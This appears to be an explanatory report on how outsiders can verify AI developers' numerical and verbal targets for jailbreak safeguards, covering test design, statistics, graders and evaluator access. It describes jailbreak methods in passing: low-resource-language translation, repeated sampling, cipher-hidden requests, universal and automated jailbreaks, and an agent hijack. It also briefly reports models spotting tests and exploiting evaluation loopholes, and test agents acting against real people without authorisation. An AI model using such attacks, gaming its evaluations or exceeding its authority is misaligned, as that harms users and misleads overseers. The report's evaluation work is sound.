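An outsider can check a numerical target more easily than a verbal one if the developer has specified how to measure it and the outsider can repeat the measurement or inspect the records. Without those conditions, a numerical target is about as hard to check as a verbal one. For example, anyone with access to Grok Code Fast 1 could have run the public MASK test to check the dishonesty rate that xAI reported, but the public could not repeat xAI's internal test on biology and chemistry.

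Comparing a reported figure with a limit takes seconds, but checking that the figure is right takes the model, the test and some money.

### What a checkable target has to specify

The same safeguards can pass or fail a target of "under 1 percent jailbreak success" depending on the test, even though the target sounds more exact than "robust to jailbreaks". The developer would have to settle at least the following points in advance for an outsider to check the earlier promise that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon will succeed. The entries on the right are invented.

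| What the developer must fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of attempts that produce a usable answer to a listed request |
| System under test | The version on sale, with all its filters and standing instructions |
| Test set and its holder | 300 requests, written and kept by a government institute |
| Attackers | Ten experienced jailbreakers with forty hours each and a cash prize |
| Grader | Two biologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
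| Sample size | 3,000 attempts |
| Pass rule | No successes, with every earlier failed test also made public |
| Retest | Every six months, and after any change to the model or filters |

The choice of grader alone can turn a high attack success rate into a low one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and graded the responses in three ways. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96 percent under a grader that only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7 percent under a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

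The number of tries per request also matters. Llama 2, one of the three models, gave no harmful answers when the researchers sent it 50 harmful requests once each, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, the stricter grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A developer could therefore report either 0 or 50 percent for the same model and requests.

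How well a safeguard performs also depends on the attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a classifier cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74 percent to 3 percent, but let through 19 percent of a different attack that had only a thirtieth of the search budget. If a target capped attack success at 5 percent, the developer could pass or fail depending on which attack it chose to test.

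The same researchers found that testing safeguards one at a time and combining the results made the whole system look stronger than it was. An outsider therefore needs a result for the whole system. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards OpenAI uses in production. They are informative about the model's training, but a reader cannot use them to work out how often an attack on the actual product would succeed.

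Outsiders cannot repeat a test if only the developer has the questions. Publishing the questions would let the developer train its model to refuse them, and a detailed list of questions about weapons could help an attacker. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem by using an attacker model to write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. It had not used that attacker in training, but it ran the attacker itself, so an outsider still has to trust the company. An institute that kept the questions secret from both the public and the developer would solve more of the problem.

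Tests also change over time. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare Astra's scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. A company that promised to stay under 1 percent for three years would have to keep running the old test alongside any new one. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether better results came from the safeguards or from changes to the test.

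### How many attempts are enough?

Assume for now that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a success rate of *p* or higher with 95 percent confidence when that chance is 5 percent or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, this requires *n* to be about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, after *n* attempts without a success, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. A ceiling of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 clean attempts, and a ceiling of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If some attempts succeed, the testers need more:

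| Successes observed | Attempts needed to show a rate under 5 percent | Under 1 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The pass rule determines whether chance is more likely to fail a good safeguard or pass a bad one. Suppose the ceiling on the success rate is 1 percent and a safeguard passes only if none of 300 attempts succeeds. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the ceiling, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. To pass reliably, a developer would need a true rate far below the ceiling, or a larger test that allowed a few successes.

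A looser rule favours the developer. Suppose a company makes 100 attempts to bypass a safeguard, and the safeguard passes if the measured success rate is under 1 percent. It then passes only if every attempt fails. A safeguard with a true rate of 2 percent would pass 13 percent of the time. If the company could make a trivial change after each failure and test again, the safeguard would have about a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in five tests. An outsider who saw only the passing result would think the safeguard had met the target, so the pass rule has to cover the earlier failures.

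### When 3,000 attempts are worth ten

Jailbreak attempts are rarely independent, because a method that works once will often work again. A tester might fail 2,000 times and then find a wording that defeats the safeguards every time. If she stops there, the measured success rate is 1 in 2,001, or 0.05 percent, which is below a ceiling of 0.1 percent. If she uses the same wording for another 999 requests, the measured rate for the same safeguards is 1,000 in 3,000, or 33 percent.

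The problem remains when every attempt fails. In the invented test above, ten people make 300 attempts each. If all 3,000 attempts use unrelated ideas, 3,000 failures are good evidence for a rate under 0.1 percent. If each person tries only small variations of one idea, the team has tested only ten ideas, and the upper bound on the share of such ideas that work is 26 percent.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases in between. If each tester makes *m* attempts and the correlation between one tester's attempts is *ρ*, then *n* attempts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

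*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between attempts, the 3,000 attempts provide as much information as about 97 independent ones, which supports a ceiling of about 3 percent on the success rate. But testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which nothing succeeded, so the developer and an outside reviewer must each assume a value, and they may well choose different ones.

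A developer could avoid this by counting attackers instead of attempts, and promising that no more than 1 percent of people with a given skill could defeat the safeguards in forty hours. To support that claim, about 300 testers would each have to try for forty hours and fail, which adds up to about 12,000 hours of work. The earlier example of a 1 percent yearly risk allowed about 1 group in 65 to get past the safeguards. Testing that directly would take about 195 red teams, each as capable as a real group, and all of them would have to fail.

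Anthropic's red-teaming method tests whether participants can find a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that gets detailed answers to every question in a fixed set (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). A language model grades each answer against a rubric, and an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid participants according to how many questions their jailbreak got the model to answer, with payments capped at $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

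An outside evaluator with the same questions and rubrics could repeat this protocol, because it fixes the questions, the grader and the threshold for a successful answer. However, the participants reported their own development time, so anyone using the results to measure effort would have to trust those reports.

### Measuring effort instead of a percentage

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the system to answer requests about biological misuse. For the second, AISI's testers needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, so their success rates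 alone would have shown almost no difference between the systems.

A developer could set a numerical target by promising that experts with no inside knowledge will need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. An outsider could refute the claim with one recorded success after 30 hours. Confirming it would be harder, because many experts would have to try and fail within 40 hours before the developer could be confident that most others would too.

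The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the tester's expertise and on what attackers already know. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own testers did, but once somebody publishes a new attack, the next person may need only minutes. The result also applies only to the kind of misuse tested. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, even for the same model, so a single figure for "the safeguards" could hide that a system is strong against biological misuse but weak against hacking.

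Automation makes human hours a less useful measure of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A target based on expert time would now have to specify which tools experts may use and how much computing power they have.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a hypothetical example to show how a developer could estimate risk from the effort that misuse takes. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-team member tries to get them answered. The developer plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the time spent, then adjusts the curves for measures it tested separately, such as banning accounts. It feeds the adjusted curves into what AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls an "uplift model"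 to estimate how much the extra work would deter or slow down real attackers. The developer then claims that the expected harm stays below a set threshold.

An outside evaluator could repeat the red teaming and check whether it produces the same curves. The assumptions about real attackers, such as how soon they would give up, are harder to check. AISI has published an interactive version of the model online, so outsiders can at least change the inputs and see which ones affect the result most.

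#### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. It also recommended measures for reaching each level. The levels give developers and auditors a shared vocabulary. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind half marks for numerical security standards, largely because it pairs RAND levels with capability thresholds. Only one other company scored above zero on that criterion.

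An auditor still has to use a lot of judgment to decide whether a company meets a numbered security level. Nobody can arrange a realistic attack by a major intelligence service, and a company that has never detected a theft may have missed one. The auditor can check concrete measures, such as whether the company encrypts the weights and how many employees can copy them. If the company had adopted RAND's list of measures, the auditor could go through it item by item. Google DeepMind treats the levels only as goals, so an auditor would also have to decide whether the company's own measures protect the weights as well as RAND's would.

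Amazon's framework is easier to check in this respect because it names particular encryption standards. An auditor could find out in a day or two whether Amazon uses them. But a company can use excellent encryption and still lose its model weights through an employee with access to the keys.

### Anthropic's red-teaming goal

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to match or outdo its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The goal covered the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would judge success with a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

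This was a verbal standard with a deadline. Anthropic did not define "substantial", and a few serious jailbreaks might reasonably count for more than many minor ones. But the goal named a specific group to beat, which made a direct comparison possible.

Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The automated red-teaming system was compared with human participants in bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Both faced the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

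These results look strong, and the *best* human submission was a demanding benchmark. But the 24 pairs are not independent tests, because a technique that worked on one question may well have worked on the other seven, and the three generations of classifiers probably shared weaknesses. The evidence is also limited to biological weapons classifiers, while the goal also covered chemical weapons.

Anthropic judged that the results met the goal and named no outside verifier. Its update does not include how it scored the submissions, how many people took part in these bounties, or whether the automated system had access to earlier human jailbreaks. Such access could matter a great deal, because improving on the winning human entries would be easier than starting from nothing. Anthropic says it plans to publish a more detailed account.

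Anthropic publicly archives the original wording of its goals, so an outsider can see that it kept the test it had set in February and finished early. An outsider cannot confirm that the automated system won 23 comparisons without the submissions, the grading rubric and the outputs from both sides. A reviewer who had all of these could probably verify the count within a few weeks, even though the goal contained no percentage.

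Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) commits the company to maintaining the rigour of its protections, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. This is a good reason not to promise a fixed result indefinitely, but a weaker reason not to promise a result on a dated test, which Anthropic could repeat as attacks improved.

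### What outside evaluators have been able to see

Some outsiders have had far more access than the public. During 2025, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers found universal jailbreaks and ways of hiding harmful requests in ciphers, and Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response. AISI also tested the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, using versions of the models that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. With such versions, a tester can check separately whether the model is able to answer a question and whether the safeguards stop it from answering, which an ordinary user cannot do.

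CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with a hijack of the AI agent and could then take over a user's session in about half its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A company that wants better safeguards may find a quick private report like this more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

The arrangements expanded in 2026. In May, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. In July, it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. OpenAI had Gray Swan, which specialises in attacks on AI systems, test how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. METR examined a company's internal work in more depth during its 11-week investigation of Anthropic, but it was studying the pace of AI research.

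Bug bounties involve more people, but each person sees less. For its 2025 programme, Anthropic invited researchers from an earlier round and took applications from experienced red-teamers, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It gave the detailed instructions only to the people it selected. Participants can show that a safeguard fails on a particular question, but they cannot see everyone else's results, so they cannot calculate an overall success rate.

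Nearly all of this access depends on the developer's consent. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, only OpenAI's and G42's described a process for outsiders to verify deployment safeguards, and both made it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so all scored zero on that criterion.

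AISI could already check a simple standard such as "no universal jailbreaks". By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so any developer of those systems that had promised there would be none would have broken its promise. The same finding doesn't settle whether a company has met a standard such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", because the company can argue that the attack took too much skill or that its monitors would have caught the user.

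Deeper access carries risks, because an evaluator may hold an unguarded model or a working jailbreak that criminals would like to steal. RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes common security rules in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that would give evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. The paper focuses on evaluation companies and independent researchers rather than regulators. Government evaluators can have accidents too. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later described changes to the security of its tests.

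Anthropic recently promised to embed independent evaluators, with more access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such work, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. If these evaluators could see the raw results and publish their own figures, they could check a numerical target properly. They could also check much of the reasoning behind a verbal one.

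### What a reviewer can do with a verbal standard

When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can see a large improvement but cannot tell whether OpenAI required 91.5 percent or would have released the model at 80 percent.

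A reviewer with the full evidence could judge the safeguards much better than someone who has only the percentage. She could read the requests that Astra did not refuse to see whether the answers would have helped an attacker. She could also check whether OpenAI's other safeguards stopped those answers, and whether the company set an internal threshold before the test or chose one afterwards. She might reasonably rate the safeguards more highly than she would from the percentage alone if the few remaining failures were all useless to a hacker, but she might reject a system that had refused 99 percent of requests if one failure was a working attack on a hospital network.

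She could also catch mistakes that do not depend on anyone's definition of "sufficient". For example, the company might have left a route to harm out of its analysis, or tested the safeguards in a version it did not release. Such mistakes would be easier to find if the company followed AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). AISI advises developers to write down what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, then gather evidence on whether the safeguards meet those requirements and reassess it regularly. It also sees value in letting third parties criticise the whole justification, and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. A company could follow all this advice without setting a numerical limit.

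To check a verbal commitment, a reviewer would have to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable, and two reviewers who agreed on every fact could reach opposite conclusions. They would have much less to disagree about if the commitment set a fixed numerical limit and an independent body controlled the test. They could check the count, the grading and the pass rule, and then tell the public whether the company had kept its promise.

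## When does meeting the number fail to show that risk is low?

A developer can meet a numerical target in an honest, independently verified test and still leave more risk than it promised. Meeting the target keeps risk within the promised limit only if the test resembles real attacks, the estimates behind the target are roughly right, and the risk model includes the main routes to harm. Publishing a target also gives the developer a reason to improve its test result faster than its safeguards.

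In the earlier worked example, 20 groups attempt a harm each year, and safeguards that remove 98.5 percent of the model's added help keep the yearly risk at 1 percent. Suppose a government institute has confirmed that a developer's safeguards reach 98.5 percent.

### What an attack success rate measures

The institute's evidence would probably include an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests that testers get the model to answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same kind of probability.

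Published success rates for jailbreak methods are often not comparable because they allow different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89 percent of requests, against 31 percent for an established method, but they sampled 392 responses per request for their own method and only one for the other. If a single try has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more varied. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88 percent on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

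Even a carefully derived target can have the same problem. In the worked example, the limit of about 1 success in 6,500 attempts was calculated for groups that each make 100 independent attempts. If each group makes 1,000, the safeguards still meet the per-attempt limit, but about 14 percent of groups get past them instead of 1.5 percent, and the yearly risk rises to about 5.9 percent.

The result also depends on which requests are tested. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Including harmless requests makes a model look less safe than it is, but a poor selection can also make it look safer. If a test of biological safeguards covered planning but left out the laboratory step at which most groups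 fail, a low success rate would be little evidence that the safeguards block the most valuable help.

Graders make mistakes as well. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

(share of real successes the grader catches × *α*) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − *α*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the grader is 80 percent accurate on each. The grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rate is 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

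Small grading errors matter more when the target is very low. If the true attack success rate is 0.1 percent, and a grader catches 90 percent of successful attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of failed ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1 percent, and a good safeguard will miss the target. If the grader instead raises no false alarms but misses three in four successful attacks, a true rate of 0.4 percent will be measured as 0.1 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the grader's accuracy separately for each system and, where relevant, each kind of attack.

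Defences with low reported attack success rates have failed against attackers who adapted to them, so a verified pass is weaker evidence about future attackers than about those in the test.

### How the target moves with the estimates

Even a perfect measurement of the safeguards would leave the other inputs uncertain. The inputs in the worked example and the table are all invented. The example assumed that the model's unrestricted help gives each group a 2 percent chance of success. The table first changes that estimate to a third of its value and to three times its value, then keeps it at 2 percent and changes the number of groups.

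| Assumption | Safeguards must remove | Help that may get through | Yearly risk if safeguards remove 98.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20 groups, 2 percent chance with help | 98.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Chance with help is 0.67 percent | 95.3 percent | 4.7 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Chance with help is 6 percent | 99.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 10 groups | 95.9 percent | 4.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
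| 40 groups | 99.7 percent | 0.3 percent | 2.0 percent |

As the chance of success rises from 0.67 to 6 percent, the share of help that may get through falls ninefold, even though the required effectiveness rises only from 95.3 to 99.5 percent. A developer that used the original estimate could pass its test and still leave more than twice the risk it had promised.

The number of groups has an even stronger effect. Doubling it cuts the permitted share about sixfold, because attacks without AI then use up most of the tolerance. With 51 groups, the risk would exceed 1 percent even if the developer withdrew the model.

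Experts disagree about inputs like these. SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy malware successfully with help from AI models of different abilities. The baseline without AI was 25 percent. For a model that could solve the hardest hacking tasks in Cybench, their estimates ranged from 40 to 65 percent.

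The model would therefore add between 15 and 40 percentage points to the chance of success at one step of the attack. If it added 40, safeguards could let through little more than a third as much help as if it added 15. If the other two success probabilities in the scenario were equally uncertain, and the experts erred in the same direction on all three, the estimated chance of completing the attack would vary more than fourfold.

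Seven experts answered every question in the pilot, with 15 minutes for each hacking task. The researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating, and reported "large divergence in opinion between experts".

When Murray and colleagues later asked experts about a ransomware attack, the experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities of success. This makes the worked example less reliable, because the number of groups has a large effect on its result. One expert gave the same estimate for one part of the attack regardless of which hacking task the model could solve. If that expert was right, a higher test score would give no information about that part of the risk.

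Murray and colleagues have experts discuss and revise their estimates, partly to reduce overconfidence. Discussion can expose misunderstandings and weak arguments, but it cannot establish which expert is right.

A developer may also rely on a test score that understates a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. If a model's score implied a 2 percent chance of success but its real ability implied 6 percent, the developer would make the safeguards too weak.

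### Tuning to the test

If a company can sell a model only when a published figure is low enough, it has a reason to work on whatever lowers that figure. Suppose a test covers half of the harmful requests that attackers actually make, and a filter lets through 2 percent of the requests in each half. The company then improves the filter so that it lets through only 0.1 percent of the tested half. The reported rate has fallen twentyfold, but attackers still get answers to 1.05 percent of their requests, down from 2 percent.

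A company can meet the number without cheating and still not show that risk is low, because fixing known weaknesses is sensible work. Even if the test questions are secret, the company can put more work into preventing the kinds of misuse it knows the test covers.

A company can also loosen the rule until its product passes. Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, traced in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how this happened at NASA.

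NASA seems to have begun with a strict rule for certifying the Shuttle's main engines: two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to separate components. Engineers then found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, even though a crack had already appeared by then. It defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

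Officials finally argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that inspections might catch cracks in time, but doubted that NASA knew enough about how fast the cracks grew. The engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, which ended because a seal failed on a booster rocket. Feynman found that the reviews of the seals had also become less strict.

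An AI developer could similarly make a jailbreak target easier to meet by no longer counting partly useful answers as successful jailbreaks.

### Harms that the model leaves out

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate of mature rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

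The managers' estimate was plainly too low, but careful estimates can also miss much of the risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, used a later model of the Shuttle to reconstruct what a detailed analysis would have found before Challenger's last flight, and concluded that the actual risk was about five times higher. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they had underestimated both dangers.

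The first full modern risk study of American nuclear reactors, published in 1975, predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents worldwide by the end of 2012, in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. The calculation did not cover the inadequate control-room instruments that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island or the operators' errors that caused the one at Chernobyl. Three accidents are too few for a precise comparison, but they show how a reasonable estimate of the risks in a model can be far below the total risk.

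The worked example also covers only groups that misuse the model through ordinary access, not theft of the weights or a model that exceeds its authority. If those two risks added another 2 percentage points to the yearly risk, even perfect protection against jailbreaks could not bring the total down to 1 percent. The example also assumes that AI leaves the number of groups unchanged, although a more helpful model might lead new groups to try.

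### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster might justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by reasoning from a reliable model. Scientists can do both for asteroid impacts, because they have records of many small ones and understand the physics of large ones. AI extinction has no close precedent and no comparable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of its probability to be guesses.

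The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more.

A good track record does not establish that a forecaster's risk estimate is accurate, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to unprecedented events. Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which one was better.

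This argument applies only to existential risk in public policy. It does not extend to forecasts of AI milestones or to companies' private use of risk forecasts, so it does not count against a developer that used the worked example to set its own target. The argument is stronger against a regulator that imposed a target for an unprecedented catastrophe than against one that imposed a target for ransomware, because earlier ransomware attacks provide some evidence.

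Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, so they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, and a regulator that ignores the estimate must still decide whether to allow a release. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that experts often guess because there is little empirical evidence. He suggests that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require probabilities.

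### How far the replies succeed

Supporters of numerical targets can answer some of these objections by publishing a range for the required effectiveness. If experts disagree about whether the chance of success with unrestricted help is 0.67 percent or 6 percent, the required effectiveness runs from 95.3 to 99.5 percent. Anywhere in that range, safeguards that remove 90 percent of the help fail and safeguards that remove 99.8 percent pass. At 98 percent, readers can see that the decision depends on which expert is right. A cautious regulator could require 99.5 percent, although testing that directly would take about 590 red teams instead of 195.

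Sensitivity analysis, which varies the estimates to see how much each affects the result, also shows where better evidence would help most. In the worked example, a government with intelligence on the number of groups could narrow the target considerably. These methods work when experts can put credible limits on the inputs, but they cannot correct for a route to harm that nobody included.

#### Safety margins

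A safety margin can cover some of the risks that an estimate omits. Benjamin and colleagues suggest margins based on the history of rockets, reactors and other complex systems. They would assume that unknown and underestimated risks are about four times as large as the known ones when a system is new, uses unfamiliar technology, is built under strong time pressure, and has managers who give cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety. Under extreme time pressure, those risks might be up to nine times as large as the known ones.

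If the developer in the worked example applied the fourfold margin to the risk its model adds, its safeguards would have to remove about 99.7 percent of the help instead of 98.5 percent. The yearly risk would then stay below 1 percent even if the chance of success with unrestricted help were 6 percent. It would slightly exceed 1 percent if there were 40 groups.

However, AI developers cannot simply borrow these margins, because Benjamin and colleagues assume that the known risk comes from a full analysis, consistent with similar systems that have long operating records. AI developers have no such records for catastrophic misuse. A margin is most useful when the risk model is broadly sound and someone can justify the margin's size from experience.

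Officials can also mistake evidence of a problem for a safety margin. Before Challenger's last flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of one third of its radius. NASA claimed a "safety factor of three" because an experiment had shown that the seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage showed that engineers did not understand the seal. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated an unexplained jailbreak as reassuring because the attacker had obtained only a third of the instructions.

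#### Revision after incidents

Campos and colleagues want developers to update their risk models and thresholds when testing reveals new dangers, and to respond to real incidents after release. Learning from incidents works best for frequent harms such as phishing, where a few months of data could show that an estimate was wrong. For rarer harms, near misses can help: a company that repeatedly caught users just before they obtained dangerous instructions would have evidence against a very low risk estimate before any attack occurred.

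Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is as low as promised. If the yearly risk were the promised 1 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent. If it were 5 percent, the chance would still be about 60 percent.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell during its first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main sources of danger. The risk fell significantly only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia, which killed both crews, revealed those dangers and led to revisions.

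#### Would a verbal standard avoid the problem?

Anyone who decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk must have some view of how many people will attempt the harm, how much the model helps them and what the analysis omits. Two executives might both call the safeguards sufficient while one assumes that 10 groups will attempt the harm and the other assumes 40. They would discover this disagreement if they had to calculate the risk numerically.

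The Shuttle's history supports this reply. NASA had contrasted "numerical probability usage" with the "engineering judgment" behind its crewed flights, and Feynman asked why, if so, the managers' judgement differed so greatly from the engineers'. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. Benjamin and colleagues collected early estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle. One from 1982, based on engineering judgement, put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while one from 1983 that relied more on data put it at about 1 in 35. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

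This is a good reply to someone who prefers a verbal standard because the estimates behind the number are uncertain, but it does not make those estimates more accurate. A company that published only "98.5 percent" would hide the uncertainty almost as much as one that wrote "sufficient".

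## Why do some developers prefer an argued case to a fixed target?

Some developers prefer an argued case because they think nobody can yet choose the right target in advance. In an argued case, the developer explains why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable and sets out its evidence and assumptions, so that critics can look for the weakest step. A safety case is a formal version, and the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy is a looser one.

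In the earlier worked example, a developer with a fixed target would publish the 98.5 percent figure and its test result. A developer with an argued case would also explain why it expected 20 groups to attempt the harm and what its tests might have missed. A critic who knew of 40 groups could dispute the conclusion directly, but would not know in advance which finding would stop the release.

### Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite

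When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that capability thresholds would discipline the company and help it persuade others. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use its evidence to urge governments and competitors to act too. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic reports that the thresholds did discipline the company, which built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard and found the burden manageable. The thresholds mostly failed to help it persuade others, partly because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

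Biology was the clearest case. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

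Anthropic also decided that it could not meet the strictest standards alone. It cites RAND's view that security level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose.

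Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer defined if-then commitments, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund summarise the reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). One argument is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also stresses how much work the ASL-3 protections took, and does not expect sufficient regulation soon. He has said that he always saw if-then commitments as a route to regulation and expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

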